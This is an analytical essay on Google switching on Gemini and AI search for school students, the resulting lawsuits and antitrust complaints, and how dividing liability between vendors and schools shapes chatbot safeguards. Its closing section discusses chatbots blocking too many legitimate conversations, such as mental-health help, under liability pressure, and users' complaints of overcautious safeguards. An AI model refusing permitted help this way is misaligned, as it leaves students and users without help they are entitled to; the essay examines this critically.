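In August 2026, Google turned on a Gemini tab in Google Classroom by default for students under 18 in districts that already allowed the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. Google pointed out that it had announced the plan in June and that administrators could turn the tab off at any time. But Jiang found that Michael Martin, the new principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, learned of the change from a news story. A blog post in June is easy to miss because many schools are closed for the summer. And a district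 that had approved the Gemini app for some purpose hadn't necessarily decided it wanted a chatbot beside every assignment.

Google Search had no comparable switch for AI. In July 2026 a Google spokesman told Education Week (2026) that "parents have controls to turn Search off", which doesn't help a family that wants Search without the chatbot. Turning off the "Search and Assistant" setting didn't remove the AI either, though an administrator could easily have thought it did. Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users* explains that people with the service turned off can still get AI Overviews, much as if they had signed out.

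Some districts have blocked these features themselves. Los Angeles Unified disabled AI Mode on students' school devices at the start of the 2026 school year and AI Overviews in November, the Associated Press reported. Amanda Kordeliski, president of the American Association of School Librarians, told K-12 Dive that many of her colleagues' districts had stopped students from conversing with Google's summary tool. A district manages its own laptops and network, so it can often block a web address or hide part of a page without the vendor's help. But this takes skilled staff, and the block may not work when a student logs into her school account on a family computer.

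The Los Angeles example could help Google defend itself against Emma Doe's parents. If the same methods were available in fall 2025, Google can argue that her school could have blocked AI Mode along with the Gemini app and ChatGPT. Her parents can answer that a school shouldn't have to invent a workaround for a feature Google added to its search engine.

### No Search without AI

In *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026), Google announced on November 3, 2026, that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search will be off for K-12 students until administrators "explicitly turn them on". Google expects to make the change in early 2027. A school that turns on Search must accept its AI features. If a school refuses them, its students will see a message "from their school" saying that Search isn't available, according to *Google is making it harder for schools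 to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026). Parents who see the message may blame the school for Google's rule.

*Google will cut off search access for students at schools* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Phillips as writing that Google had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers, and that schools "should have control over AI in their classrooms". He told the New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated". Google said the policy gave schools "more choice, not less".

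That description is fair for Gemini. The policy reverses the August default, so no student will get the chatbot merely because an administrator missed an announcement. For Search, schools gain an official way to refuse everything, but they still have no official way to get only ordinary search results, which many of them want. The integration may well be difficult to undo, but Google designed it, and districts with much less access to the software have managed to block parts of it.

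Google announced the policy alongside a wider release of Guided Learning, a mode in which the AI asks a student step-by-step questions before giving answers. The company began adding it to Google Classroom worldwide and planned to test it in Search at selected US schools. In an eight-week randomized trial with 1,763 students at 12 schools in Sierra Leone, those who used Guided Learning gained 0.258 standard deviations more in mathematics than the control group. Google's researchers equate this with more than a year of typical progress (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

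The trial supports offering schools a tutor, but it provides little evidence about whether schools should have to accept AI answers in their search results, which work differently. Common Sense Media also found that students could easily leave Guided Learning and get the chatbot to write their essays.

### Replies from lawmakers and districts

Senator Bernie Sanders called Google's policy "extortion". Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until 2025, said it showed "the danger of allowing an unregulated monopolist to control an essential service", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google K-12 Plan Tying Search to AI Opt-In Draws Backlash, TechCrunch Reports* (2026). On November 9 Senator Edward Markey wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that the company reverse a policy that put schools in an "impossible position" (CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for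 controversial AI school policy*). Some Google employees also objected.

The country's two largest school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, had already announced one-year moratoriums in September on students' use of generative AI. After Google's announcement, Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer in Los Angeles, drew applause from the audience when he told a school board committee that the district wasn't bound to Google's products.

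On December 1 dozens of members of Congress asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate, in a letter accusing Google of using its dominance in search to overtake rival AI tutoring companies. The FTC's head of consumer protection, Chris Mufarrige, told senators the same day that the agency was taking the issue "very, very seriously", but wouldn't say whether it had opened an investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026).

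The lawmakers' complaint resembles a claim of tying, in which a company with power over one product requires customers to take another product to get the first. In August 2024, in a case brought by the Department of Justice and several states, a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Singh and Morton (2025), in *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, had already made a tying argument on behalf of publishers, who can't keep their articles out of Google's AI without losing their place in its search results.

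Google can answer that AI summaries are part of a modern search engine. Microsoft made a similar argument about including its web browser in Windows. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court refused to treat that combination as automatically illegal, because combining software can benefit users. But it held Microsoft liable for leaving the browser out of the tool that people used to remove programs. Schools have a comparable complaint that Search has no switch for turning off AI summaries.

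An antitrust ruling against Google would be useful in an injury case mainly as evidence that schools had less choice than Google says. It wouldn't show that Google's AI is unsafe for children.

### The Texas class action

Also on December 1, parents from eight states sued Google, its parent company Alphabet and its AI laboratory DeepMind in federal court in Marshall, Texas. They want to represent students and parents across the country. Their lawyers include EdTech Law Center, which also represents Emma Doe's family.

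According to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), the parents allege that Google knowingly supplied schools with defective products, built too many routes to AI into them, and used its monopoly to coerce schools into accepting them. They say this has harmed children's education, mental health and privacy, and that Google's AI has encouraged children to kill themselves or run away from home. One mother told Bloomberg that she had tried to keep her son away from screens but eventually bought a Chromebook because he needed it for homework. She now worries about how having to monitor his every keystroke would affect their relationship.

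The parents want a formal declaration of their rights and an injunction, but no damages. They ask the court to make Google remove Gemini from its education products or let schools and parents control whether students use it. Removal would take Gemini away even from districts that want it, while local control would give districts a choice that Google's policy doesn't allow and more responsibility for what they choose.

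An injunction suits the parents' aim of protecting children who are still using the products, and it makes a class action much more practical. Under federal rules, people who seek damages as a class must normally show that the questions they share outweigh their individual ones. Whether AI harmed a particular child, and how badly, is an individual question, and there could be millions of children in the class. A single order that protects everyone avoids most of that problem. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs can't use this easier route for individual claims to money. A child who has already been hurt would therefore get no compensation from the Texas suit and would need a separate case like Emma's.

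The parents still have to show that the threatened harm comes from Google. Under the new policy, Google can argue that any student who encounters its AI at school does so because an administrator turned it on. The parents can rely on *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), in which the Supreme Court held that a defendant can be responsible for an injury caused through someone else if the defendant had a "determinative or coercive effect" on that person's decision. The Texas court may therefore have to decide how free schools are in practice to refuse the AI.

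Google replied that it would review the claims and that it gives schools control over classroom technology, including the ability to "manage access, set digital curfews, and combat distractions". Google has reason to emphasize that schools choose freely, because in the 2025 privacy suit reported by MLex, it relied on schools' consent to collect students' data. That consent means less if the schools had no realistic alternative.

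### What other vendors let schools control

Google's main competitors have set stricter limits on student accounts. The table compares the general chatbots, using Jiang's account for the other companies.

| Product | Students who can use it through school | Starting setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | All ages | Off from early 2027; on in Google Classroom since August 2026 in districts that already allowed Gemini |
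| AI in Google Search | All ages | Comes with Search; both off from early 2027 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 13 and over | Off until an administrator turns it on |
| ChatGPT | None, since the teen version runs on personal accounts | No student access |
| Claude | None, since Anthropic's classroom product is for teachers | No student access |

Microsoft's approach shows that a large vendor can enforce a minimum age and wait for permission. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid the problem by not supplying students through schools, but the district then has no control over a teenager's use of a personal ChatGPT account.

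An age limit and an on/off switch don't let a school decide what the chatbot does. Common Sense Media found that once administrators turn Gemini on, they can't stop students from using it to talk about personal or mental health problems. A district might reasonably want Gemini to help with chemistry homework but not to have late-night conversations about despair, and Google doesn't offer that option. Google does let schools see Gemini's logs, which Emma's parents say it doesn't do for AI Mode.

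Teachers have some finer controls. In *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead*, Mennuti (2026) announced that they would be able to lock students into Guided Learning. This requires a paid edition or add-on and a Chromebook for everyone in the class. It also applies only during class time, when a teacher is already there to supervise.

A purpose-built tutor can be easier to control. Khan Academy launched Khanmigo with a way for teachers and parents to read students' conversations. Khanmigo is also a separate product, so a district that decides against it loses only a tutor. But a district with several such tools has to learn several sets of controls. Even Google's own products cause this difficulty. Tammy Wincup, the chief executive of Securly, told Jiang that administrators were playing "whack-a-mole" to find all the places where students could reach Gemini.

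### Whether a district can go elsewhere

Leaving Google would be expensive for a school district, although the company's defenders can say that nobody forces districts to use its products. In addition to the Chromebooks in about 80% of US classrooms, almost 70% of US schools use Google's package of school software, according to a lawsuit described in Government Technology's *California Parents Sue Google, Alleging It Tracks Students*. Market share alone doesn't prove that schools can't leave, since they may simply like the products. But if a district with 10,000 students replaced each student's Chromebook with a $300 laptop, it would spend $3 million on the laptops alone, and retraining teachers and moving assignments would add to that cost.

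Google's policy ties AI to Search, but a district can give up Search and keep its Chromebooks, Google Docs and Google Classroom. Administrators can set a different search engine on the laptops they manage. The main alternatives are free, and some districts are already considering them. Other search engines have added AI too, but DuckDuckGo, for example, has let users turn off its AI answers.

The best argument against calling the policy coercive is that a district leaving Google Search would mainly lose the quality of Google's results and the convenience of a familiar tool. Those losses matter, but a careful district might accept them to protect its 11-year-olds. Leaving would be harder if Google attached the same condition to Docs or Classroom, which hold years of schoolwork.

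The moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles suggest that schools can keep AI off school accounts altogether, but this won't keep it away from students. Martin, the Ohio principal, said nearly all of his students already had it on their smartphones. Still, a school that doesn't supply the chatbot is in a much better legal position, since its duty doesn't normally extend to what students do at home on their own phones.

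Contracts are a weaker solution for districts that stay with Google. A district could ask for a contract clause that lets it use Search without AI, but Google has little reason to agree if it doubts that the district will leave.

### Who is responsible for a setting

Courts often treat control as evidence of a duty. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway relied partly on the company's ability to control the risk it had created. If only the vendor can change a setting, a family has a stronger claim against the vendor. Letting the school change the setting may shift some of the responsibility back to the school.

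*Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a New York case about school buses, shows how this can happen. A bus company had bought buses without an optional alarm that sounds in reverse, and one of the buses backed into a driver in the company's parking yard. The company's president had known about the alarm but didn't want the noise to disturb the neighbors. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer isn't liable for leaving out an optional safety feature if the buyer knows the product well and knows the feature is available, the product is reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses, and the buyer can weigh the risks for its own use.

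A vendor would struggle to meet the first condition if it had switched on a chatbot that an administrator only later read about in the news. It would have a stronger case if the administrator had turned the chatbot on after reading an accurate account of its dangers. But the bus company could get its buses with or without the alarm, whereas a district can't get Search without AI, so turning on Search is weaker evidence that the district considered the AI safe. And a district can't be blamed for failing to use a control that doesn't exist, such as one that limits Gemini to schoolwork.

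Other courts are less willing to let a manufacturer rely on its customers. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing* (1972), a minor injured his hand in a punch press that had no guard. The manufacturer said its customers normally installed guards, but New Jersey's highest court held that it still had to fit a safety device itself if doing so was feasible. The nonprofits EPIC and Fairplay made a similar argument about families in their *Letter to FTC re Google Gemini* (2025), writing that Google "cannot shift responsibility onto parents" by offering advice and a way to opt out. On this view, a vendor should build crisis safeguards into every student account and let schools decide matters such as which grades may use the chatbot.

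Suppose a middle school turns on Search for its sixth graders in February 2027, and AI Mode then harms one of them. Her family can argue that the school had plenty of warning, including Common Sense Media's rating and Emma's lawsuit. Google can argue that an administrator deliberately turned Search on. The school can say that it wanted a search engine, though the family will ask why it didn't use a different one. A jury might well divide the fault between Google and the school. But a court may decide that governmental immunity protects the school because its decision was discretionary, and the family might then be unable to collect the school's share of the damages.

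## Which division of liability leads vendors to build better safeguards

When a jury divides fault between a vendor and a school, it decides who pays one family, but it also affects students who haven't been hurt, because other vendors will use the decision to judge whether a safeguard is worth building. Economists have studied this effect of accident law since the 1960s. They usually start by assuming that each party cares only about its own costs. Most schools and many engineers care about more than that, but the assumption shows which rules would work without goodwill.

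### When a precaution is worth its cost

The best-known test for carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. A barge broke loose from a pier in January 1944 and sank with a cargo of government flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. To decide whether his absence was careless, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Under the Hand formula, a party is careless if it skips a precaution when B is less than P times L. Hand held the barge's owner partly responsible because the attendant had no good excuse for being away during working hours.

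A court could apply the same test to a chatbot. Suppose it has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a $5 million injury in a group of schools, an expected loss of $50,000 a year. An alert system that halved the chance would be worth having if it cost less than $25,000 a year. The test compares the system's cost with the reduction in expected loss because few precautions remove a risk completely.

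The formula is hard to apply because a court may have to estimate the cost and effect of a safeguard that nobody has built. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed the easier task of identifying the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. That party is known as the cheapest cost avoider, because it can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost. It pays for the accident even if it wasn't careless, so it has reason to find the worthwhile precautions itself.

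Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* describes a school case in which an Italian court used this reasoning. A girl in a gym class fell against a glass wall and was badly hurt, and her parents sued the education minister. In 2003 the Tribunal of Venice found the authorities negligent, partly because the school began using unbreakable glass only after the accident. The judge added that it was efficient to hold liable the party best able to control the risk, since the girl could have protected herself only by skipping the class. A school has much less control over how a chatbot answers a suicidal child than this school had over the glass in its gym.

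In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two rules. In his basic model, a company that can pay its debts takes the right precautions under either one. But he showed that negligence law leads to too much of a risky activity, because a careful company doesn't pay for the injuries that still happen. A vendor with adequate safeguards could put its chatbot in every grade without taking those injuries into account. Under strict liability it would have to pay for them, and might decide not to offer the chatbot to second graders.

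### One vendor and 1,000 districts

Imagine a vendor that supplies a chatbot to 1,000 districts. The amounts that follow are invented.

- With no further precautions, the chatbot causes an average of $5 million of harm a year, or $5,000 per district.
- For $2 million a year, the vendor can add a safeguard that detects crises and alerts the school. It cuts the harm to $1 million.
- Without the safeguard, a district can pay $10,000 for extra supervision, but this prevents only $3,000 of harm because staff can't see most conversations.
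- Once the safeguard exists, a district can spend $500 on a named adult who answers the alerts. This prevents another $600 of harm.

Under Hand's test, the vendor should build the safeguard because it costs $2 million and prevents $4 million of harm. Districts should name an adult to answer alerts but shouldn't buy the extra supervision. If everyone does this, the safeguard, the named adults ($500,000) and the remaining harm ($400,000) cost $2.9 million in total, the lowest available.

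| Who is liable | What the vendor does | What districts do | Harm plus precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools only | Builds no safeguard | Add no supervision | $5.0 million |
| Vendor, under strict liability | Builds the safeguard | Name no adult | $3.0 million |
| Vendor, minus the school's share of fault | Builds the safeguard | Name an adult | $2.9 million |
| Schools, with full indemnity from the vendor | Builds the safeguard | Name no adult | $3.0 million |

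If only schools are liable, and they pay for all the harm, each district expects to lose $5,000 a year. It won't spend $10,000 on supervision that saves it $3,000. The vendor loses nothing, so it won't spend $2 million on the safeguard. Districts could offer to pay for the safeguard, which would save each of them $4,000, but at least 500 would have to contribute that full amount to cover the cost. Under ordinary negligence law, districts have even less reason to pay for it. Districts aren't careless if they skip supervision that costs more than it saves, so unless they were careless to adopt the chatbot at all, they owe nothing and families bear the $5 million loss.

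Strict liability gives the vendor a reason to build the safeguard, because spending $2 million on it and paying $1 million for the remaining harm is less than paying $5 million for the harm without it. But districts no longer pay for injuries, so they have no financial reason to spend $500 on answering alerts. The vendor could give each district a $550 discount for naming an adult to answer them, and would save $600 in return, as long as it could check that the adult really does.

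Reducing the vendor's liability by the school's share of fault gives both parties a reason to act. Ignoring alerts is careless, so a district that would have to pay for the resulting $600 of harm will spend the $500 on the adult instead. This depends on juries dividing fault accurately. If a jury charged the district with only half of the $600, ignoring the alerts would be cheaper. Paying for the adult saves the district money only if its share exceeds five-sixths.

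An inaccurate split can also remove the vendor's incentive. If juries routinely assigned 60% of the fault to schools for poor supervision, whether or not the safeguard existed, the vendor would pay $2 million a year without the safeguard. With it, the vendor would pay $2.4 million, made up of $2 million to run the safeguard and $400,000 for its share of the remaining harm, so it wouldn't build it. In this example, the vendor would build the safeguard only if it expected to bear more than half the fault, which is a reason for courts to be careful when a vendor argues that teachers should have been watching.

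Full indemnity from the vendor has nearly the same effect as strict liability, since the vendor repays whatever districts owe. An exception for districts that leave alerts unanswered would restore their reason to assign someone to answer them. If districts indemnified the vendor instead, the result would be the same as under school-only liability.

In this example, making the vendor pay saves $2 million a year, and getting the schools' part right saves another $100,000. With different numbers, the schools' part could matter more. If a teacher supervising a lesson could prevent $3,000 of harm for $1,000, a rule that ignored the school's carelessness would waste much more.

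Some harm, here $400 per district, remains even when both sides are careful. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) argues that splitting this remaining loss can sometimes work better than charging it to one side. Economists long worried that splitting losses would weaken everyone's incentives, but the paper argues that this worry doesn't apply when nobody was careless. School chatbots may suit this approach, because the vendor influences how long students keep talking and the district decides which grades have access.

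### When the vendor can't pay or the school doesn't have to

Now suppose the vendor has only $1 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes companies and people too poor to pay what they owe for an accident. It gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Likewise, the vendor can lose no more than $1 million, so it has no reason to spend $2 million on a safeguard. The yearly total returns to $5 million under all four rules. Families bear $4 million of that if they can sue only the vendor. If the vendor had promised full indemnity, districts would bear that $4 million instead.

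Rare disasters make this worse. If the $5 million average came from one $50 million judgment every ten years, a vendor with $1 million would expect to lose only $100,000 a year.

Shavell also found that negligence law can give a moderately poor company a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. Suppose the vendor has $2.5 million to lose and can pay for the safeguard from its income. Under strict liability, building the safeguard would cost it $3 million, $2 million for the safeguard and $1 million for the harm that remains, so it would rather risk the $2.5 million. Under negligence law, the vendor isn't liable for the remaining harm if it builds the safeguard, so it spends the $2 million rather than risk $2.5 million.

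Governmental immunity causes a different problem, even when the vendor can pay, because districts owe families nothing. Strict vendor liability still leads the vendor to build the safeguard. But if the vendor's liability shrinks by the school's share of fault, families must absorb that share, and districts lose their reason to name an adult. An indemnity has no effect, because an immune district has no debts for the vendor to cover. If families could sue only schools, no one would pay and the vendor would build nothing. If the district is immune and the vendor has only $1 million, families bear at least $4 million a year whichever rule applies.

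### Lawsuits compared with rules

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Vendors know their products better than regulators do, which favors lawsuits to some extent because liability lets vendors choose the precautions. But Shavell (2008) adds in *Liability for Accidents* that lawsuits work best when victims can readily see how the harm came about, and a parent who has never seen the conversations can't do that. The risk of insolvency favors rules over lawsuits, at least for startups.

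In the example, missed lawsuits weaken the vendor's incentive to build the safeguard. If families recover for only one injury in four, the vendor expects to pay $1.25 million a year without the safeguard and $250,000 with it. The safeguard then saves the vendor $1 million but costs $2 million, so the vendor won't build it, even though the harm to students is the same as before.

Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that lawyers, litigants' time and other legal costs add up to at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. Compensating families for the remaining $1 million of harm would add about $1 million in legal costs. That raises the total under strict vendor liability from $3 million to $4 million, which is still less than the original $5 million. The extra money is well spent only if the threat of suits leads vendors to prevent injuries, because ordinary insurance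 can compensate people more cheaply.

Regulation and lawsuits have different weaknesses, so combining them makes sense. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, rules fail because the regulator knows too little, and lawsuits fail because companies may escape suit or be unable to pay. A legislature could require safeguards that an inspector can easily check, such as a current emergency contact, and leave vendors liable for dangers the rule doesn't mention.

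### Joint liability, insurance, safe harbors and statutory damages

Under joint liability, a family can collect all its damages from either the vendor or the school. Whichever one pays can then demand the other's share, a claim lawyers call contribution. If both can pay, their final shares and incentives are the same as under divided fault, so the choice of rule matters when one of them can't pay or doesn't have to.

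When juries assign 60% of the fault to schools and the schools are immune, joint liability leaves the vendor owing the whole $5 million, so it builds the safeguard after all. If the vendor has only $1 million, a district without immunity must cover the rest, even if its own fault was minor. That seems harsh, but it gives districts a strong reason to check, before signing, whether a vendor can pay. The AI LEAD Act's rule on insolvent developers would have a similar effect.

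Requiring insurance addresses the problem of a vendor too poor to pay damages. An insurer that could judge the safeguard would charge about $5 million a year without it and $1 million with it, plus the insurer's own costs, so the vendor would save money by building it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on the most advanced AI models, calls insolvency the standard case for requiring insurance, because a company that can't pay for an accident has little reason to insure against one. It cites strong evidence from environmental law that poor companies behave as the theory predicts, and says that insurance mandates can improve outcomes.

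The weakness of compulsory insurance is that insurers may not be able to tell how careful a vendor is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that required insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. If the premium were $5 million with or without the safeguard, the vendor would gain nothing from building it. Insurers have little experience of school chatbots, and those now excluding generative AI may not offer the cover at all. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers as a way to limit losses. The lawyers then keep the findings about what went wrong secret, so other companies can't learn from them.

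A legislature could instead require every vendor to hold a minimum amount of money. This would keep out the vendor with $1 million. It would also keep out a careful startup that could afford its average losses but not the losses of its worst year.

A safe harbor protects companies from liability if they meet a stated standard. An early version of SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have given AI developers a defense against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models. In the example, if certification required the safeguard, a solvent vendor would spend $2 million on it to avoid $5 million in liability.

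A weak certificate would do harm. Suppose it required only a hotline banner that cost $100,000 and cut the harm to $4.5 million. A certified vendor would have no financial reason to do more, and the yearly total would be $4.6 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes blanket immunity in exchange for certification as a crude substitute for liability insurance. A voluntary safe harbor also wouldn't change what the vendor with $1 million does, because that vendor won't spend $2 million to avoid losing $1 million. Certification would affect that vendor only if it were a condition of selling to schools.

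The best argument for a safe harbor is that some products are worth more to society than their vendors can charge for them. Suppose a tutor gives students in each district $10,000 worth of learning, but district budgets limit the price to $2,500. If strict liability brings the vendor's costs to $3,000 per district, the vendor leaves the market. If certification limited those costs to the $2,000 safeguard, the vendor would stay. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that replacing lawsuits with regulation can be efficient in such cases, though this also depends on how competent the regulators and courts are. Relying on the certifier would be less risky if certificates expired with each new model and didn't protect vendors that hid dangerous test results.

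Statutory damages are fixed sums that a law awards for each violation, like the $1,000 minimum in California's first chatbot law and in Oregon's. They help where injuries are hard to prove. If the law required the safeguard and let each student whose crisis the chatbot missed claim $1,000 without showing what caused her illness, 2,000 claims a year would cost the vendor as much as the safeguard.

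Larger awards can also make up for missed lawsuits. *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability* gives the example of a manufacturer whose defective bolts go unrecognized in four out of five accidents. The manufacturer will spend too little on safety unless it expects to pay five times the actual damage when the defect is recognized. In the chatbot example, where families recover for one injury in four, quadrupled damages would restore the vendor's incentive to build the safeguard.

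But fixed statutory damages can far exceed the harm. If the same failure affected 100,000 students, the vendor could owe $100 million even if most of them had suffered no loss. Shavell warns that when courts might misjudge who was careless, damages larger than the harm can lead companies to take excessive care. Statutory damages also don't affect a vendor that has no assets left to lose.

### Whether lawsuits changed the chatbots

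Character.AI has made some of the largest changes. It introduced measures to block minors from sexual conversations on the day Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It added parental controls in March 2025. On October 29, 2025, after several more lawsuits, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by November 25, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

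The timing suggests that liability mattered. The ban came five months after Judge Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, and ten weeks before the companies announced a settlement. A company trying to settle such cases has a reason to end the practice at issue.

But the company also faced other pressures. The Federal Trade Commission had opened its inquiry in September, and two senators had announced a bill on AI companions and minors the day before the ban. The company attributed its decision to news reports and to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. Futurism noted that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. Leaving out the lawsuits is weak evidence that they didn't matter, since a defendant rarely wants to say that a suit exposed a danger in its product. The October 2024 measures are harder to credit to Garcia's suit. Nobody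 designs and tests such changes in a day, so the company had either expected the suit or planned the measures for other reasons.

OpenAI moved faster. Adam Raine's parents sued the company on August 26, 2025, and *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls* (Belanger, 2025) traces a series of safety updates from that day onward. On September 2, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month, and it released them on September 29.

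OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how a parent and a teenager can link their accounts, which reduces graphic content and sexual or violent role-play on the teenager's account. The parent can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. If the system detects possible self-harm, a small trained team reviews the situation and contacts the parent if there are signs of acute distress. This resembles what the Raines said the company should have done for their son.

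The lawsuit probably influenced when OpenAI released the controls, but again it wasn't the only pressure. Claims Journal noted that the suit followed a string of other reports about heavy users and harmful behavior. OpenAI says it worked on the controls with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were also reviewing its plan to restructure the company. Character.AI had already offered similar controls for six months. OpenAI may have begun the work before the suit, since it released a fairly complicated system less than five weeks afterward.

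Publicity can lead vendors to add safeguards even without a lawsuit. Meta announced new limits on its chatbots' conversations with teenagers soon after Reuters reported that its internal rules had allowed flirty chats with children. Google's decision to turn its school AI off by default became public one day after Emma Doe's parents sued, probably too soon for the suit to have caused it. A good test of the effect of lawsuits would compare vendors facing them with similar vendors that weren't, but the same reporters and regulators were watching nearly all the large vendors.

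### Evidence from other industries

Medical devices allow a better comparison, because lawsuits tend to concentrate on particular types of device. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that companies introduced fewer new products in the categories that attracted lawsuits. The decline didn't spread to other categories, and patent filings didn't fall. Litigation also appeared to lead companies to develop safer devices. If school chatbots followed this pattern, lawsuits would leave districts with fewer but safer new products to choose from.

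The comparison is limited because no public database records injuries linked to school chatbots. Device makers, by contrast, work under a federal regulator that collects injury reports, and the researchers found that public information about those injuries substantially affected how likely companies were to be sued.

Holding suppliers liable can also reduce innovation by the companies that buy from them. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines what happened when companies that supplied polymers for medical implants faced a sharply higher risk of being sued. Innovation in implants fell by a large amount, while patenting of the polymers themselves didn't change significantly. Implants were a small market for the suppliers, so they lost little by withdrawing. In 1998 Congress passed a law shielding many suppliers of implant materials from suits.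 Similarly, if a tutoring startup pays a model developer $50,000 a year and one claim could cost millions, the developer may refuse to let its model be used with children. The component-supplier rule reduces this danger by limiting when developers are liable.

Studies of accident law in general are less encouraging. *Does Tort Deter?*, by van Rooij and Brownlee, examined reviews of the research in several fields. The evidence established whether liability prevents harmful behavior in only one of them, directors' liability to shareholders, which has little in common with an injured child's claim. Researchers can seldom observe the same industry with and without liability, so inconclusive evidence doesn't show that liability fails. But it does limit the worked example, which describes incentives and can't predict how many injuries a rule would prevent.

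### Withdrawal, over-refusal and safeguards for show

Withdrawing a product is the simplest way to avoid being sued, but it can hurt people who depend on it. Before Character.AI's ban took effect, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley warned that some young users might be at risk of self-harm when they lost their chatbots, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban*. Character.AI reduced teenagers' daily hours in advance and gave them lists of other forums and mental health resources. A district that turns off a chatbot midyear should take similar steps, especially for students who have triggered alerts.

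Liability could also make vendors block too many conversations, as opponents of tort claims warn. Suppose the vendor in the example could also block every conversation about mental health. This would cost it $100,000 a year and prevent $200,000 of the remaining harm, but deprive students of help worth $1 million. A vendor that pays for injuries but not for lost help would block the conversations.

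Doctors face a similar imbalance. Van Dijck reviewed the research on whether it leads them to order unnecessary tests, a practice called "defensive medicine", and found that the evidence was weak and the concern existed mainly in physicians' minds. That offers some reassurance about chatbots, but a vendor can change millions of replies with one update, while a doctor decides about one patient at a time. Belanger reported that adult ChatGPT users were already complaining in September 2025 that OpenAI's new safeguards treated them like children. Districts and regulators can discourage excessive caution by testing for needless refusals as well as dangerous answers.

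Vendors have the most reason to build safeguards for show when a court or regulator judges them by their products' features. Under negligence law, a vendor may gain as much from a precaution that impresses a jury as from one that works. OpenAI's parental controls do nothing for a teenager whose parents never link an account, and a teenager who has linked one can unlink it, although the parent is notified. Character.AI's ban depends on telling who is under 18, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about its age checks the day after the announcement. Both safeguards may still help many children. They should be judged by whether dangerous conversations become rarer, but outsiders can't measure that without the companies' data.

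Strict liability has an advantage here because a vendor that pays for every injury its defective product causes gains nothing from a feature that only looks protective, and has more reason to find out what works. *The Efficiency of the Tort System as a Mechanism for Deterrence* describes how a company may avoid safety research for fear of creating records that a plaintiff could use in court. That fear is greatest in a negligence case, where the family tries to show what the company knew, but it remains under strict liability because a failed internal test can still help prove a defect. A rule that made every vendor run the same tests and publish the results would remove the incentive to avoid this research.
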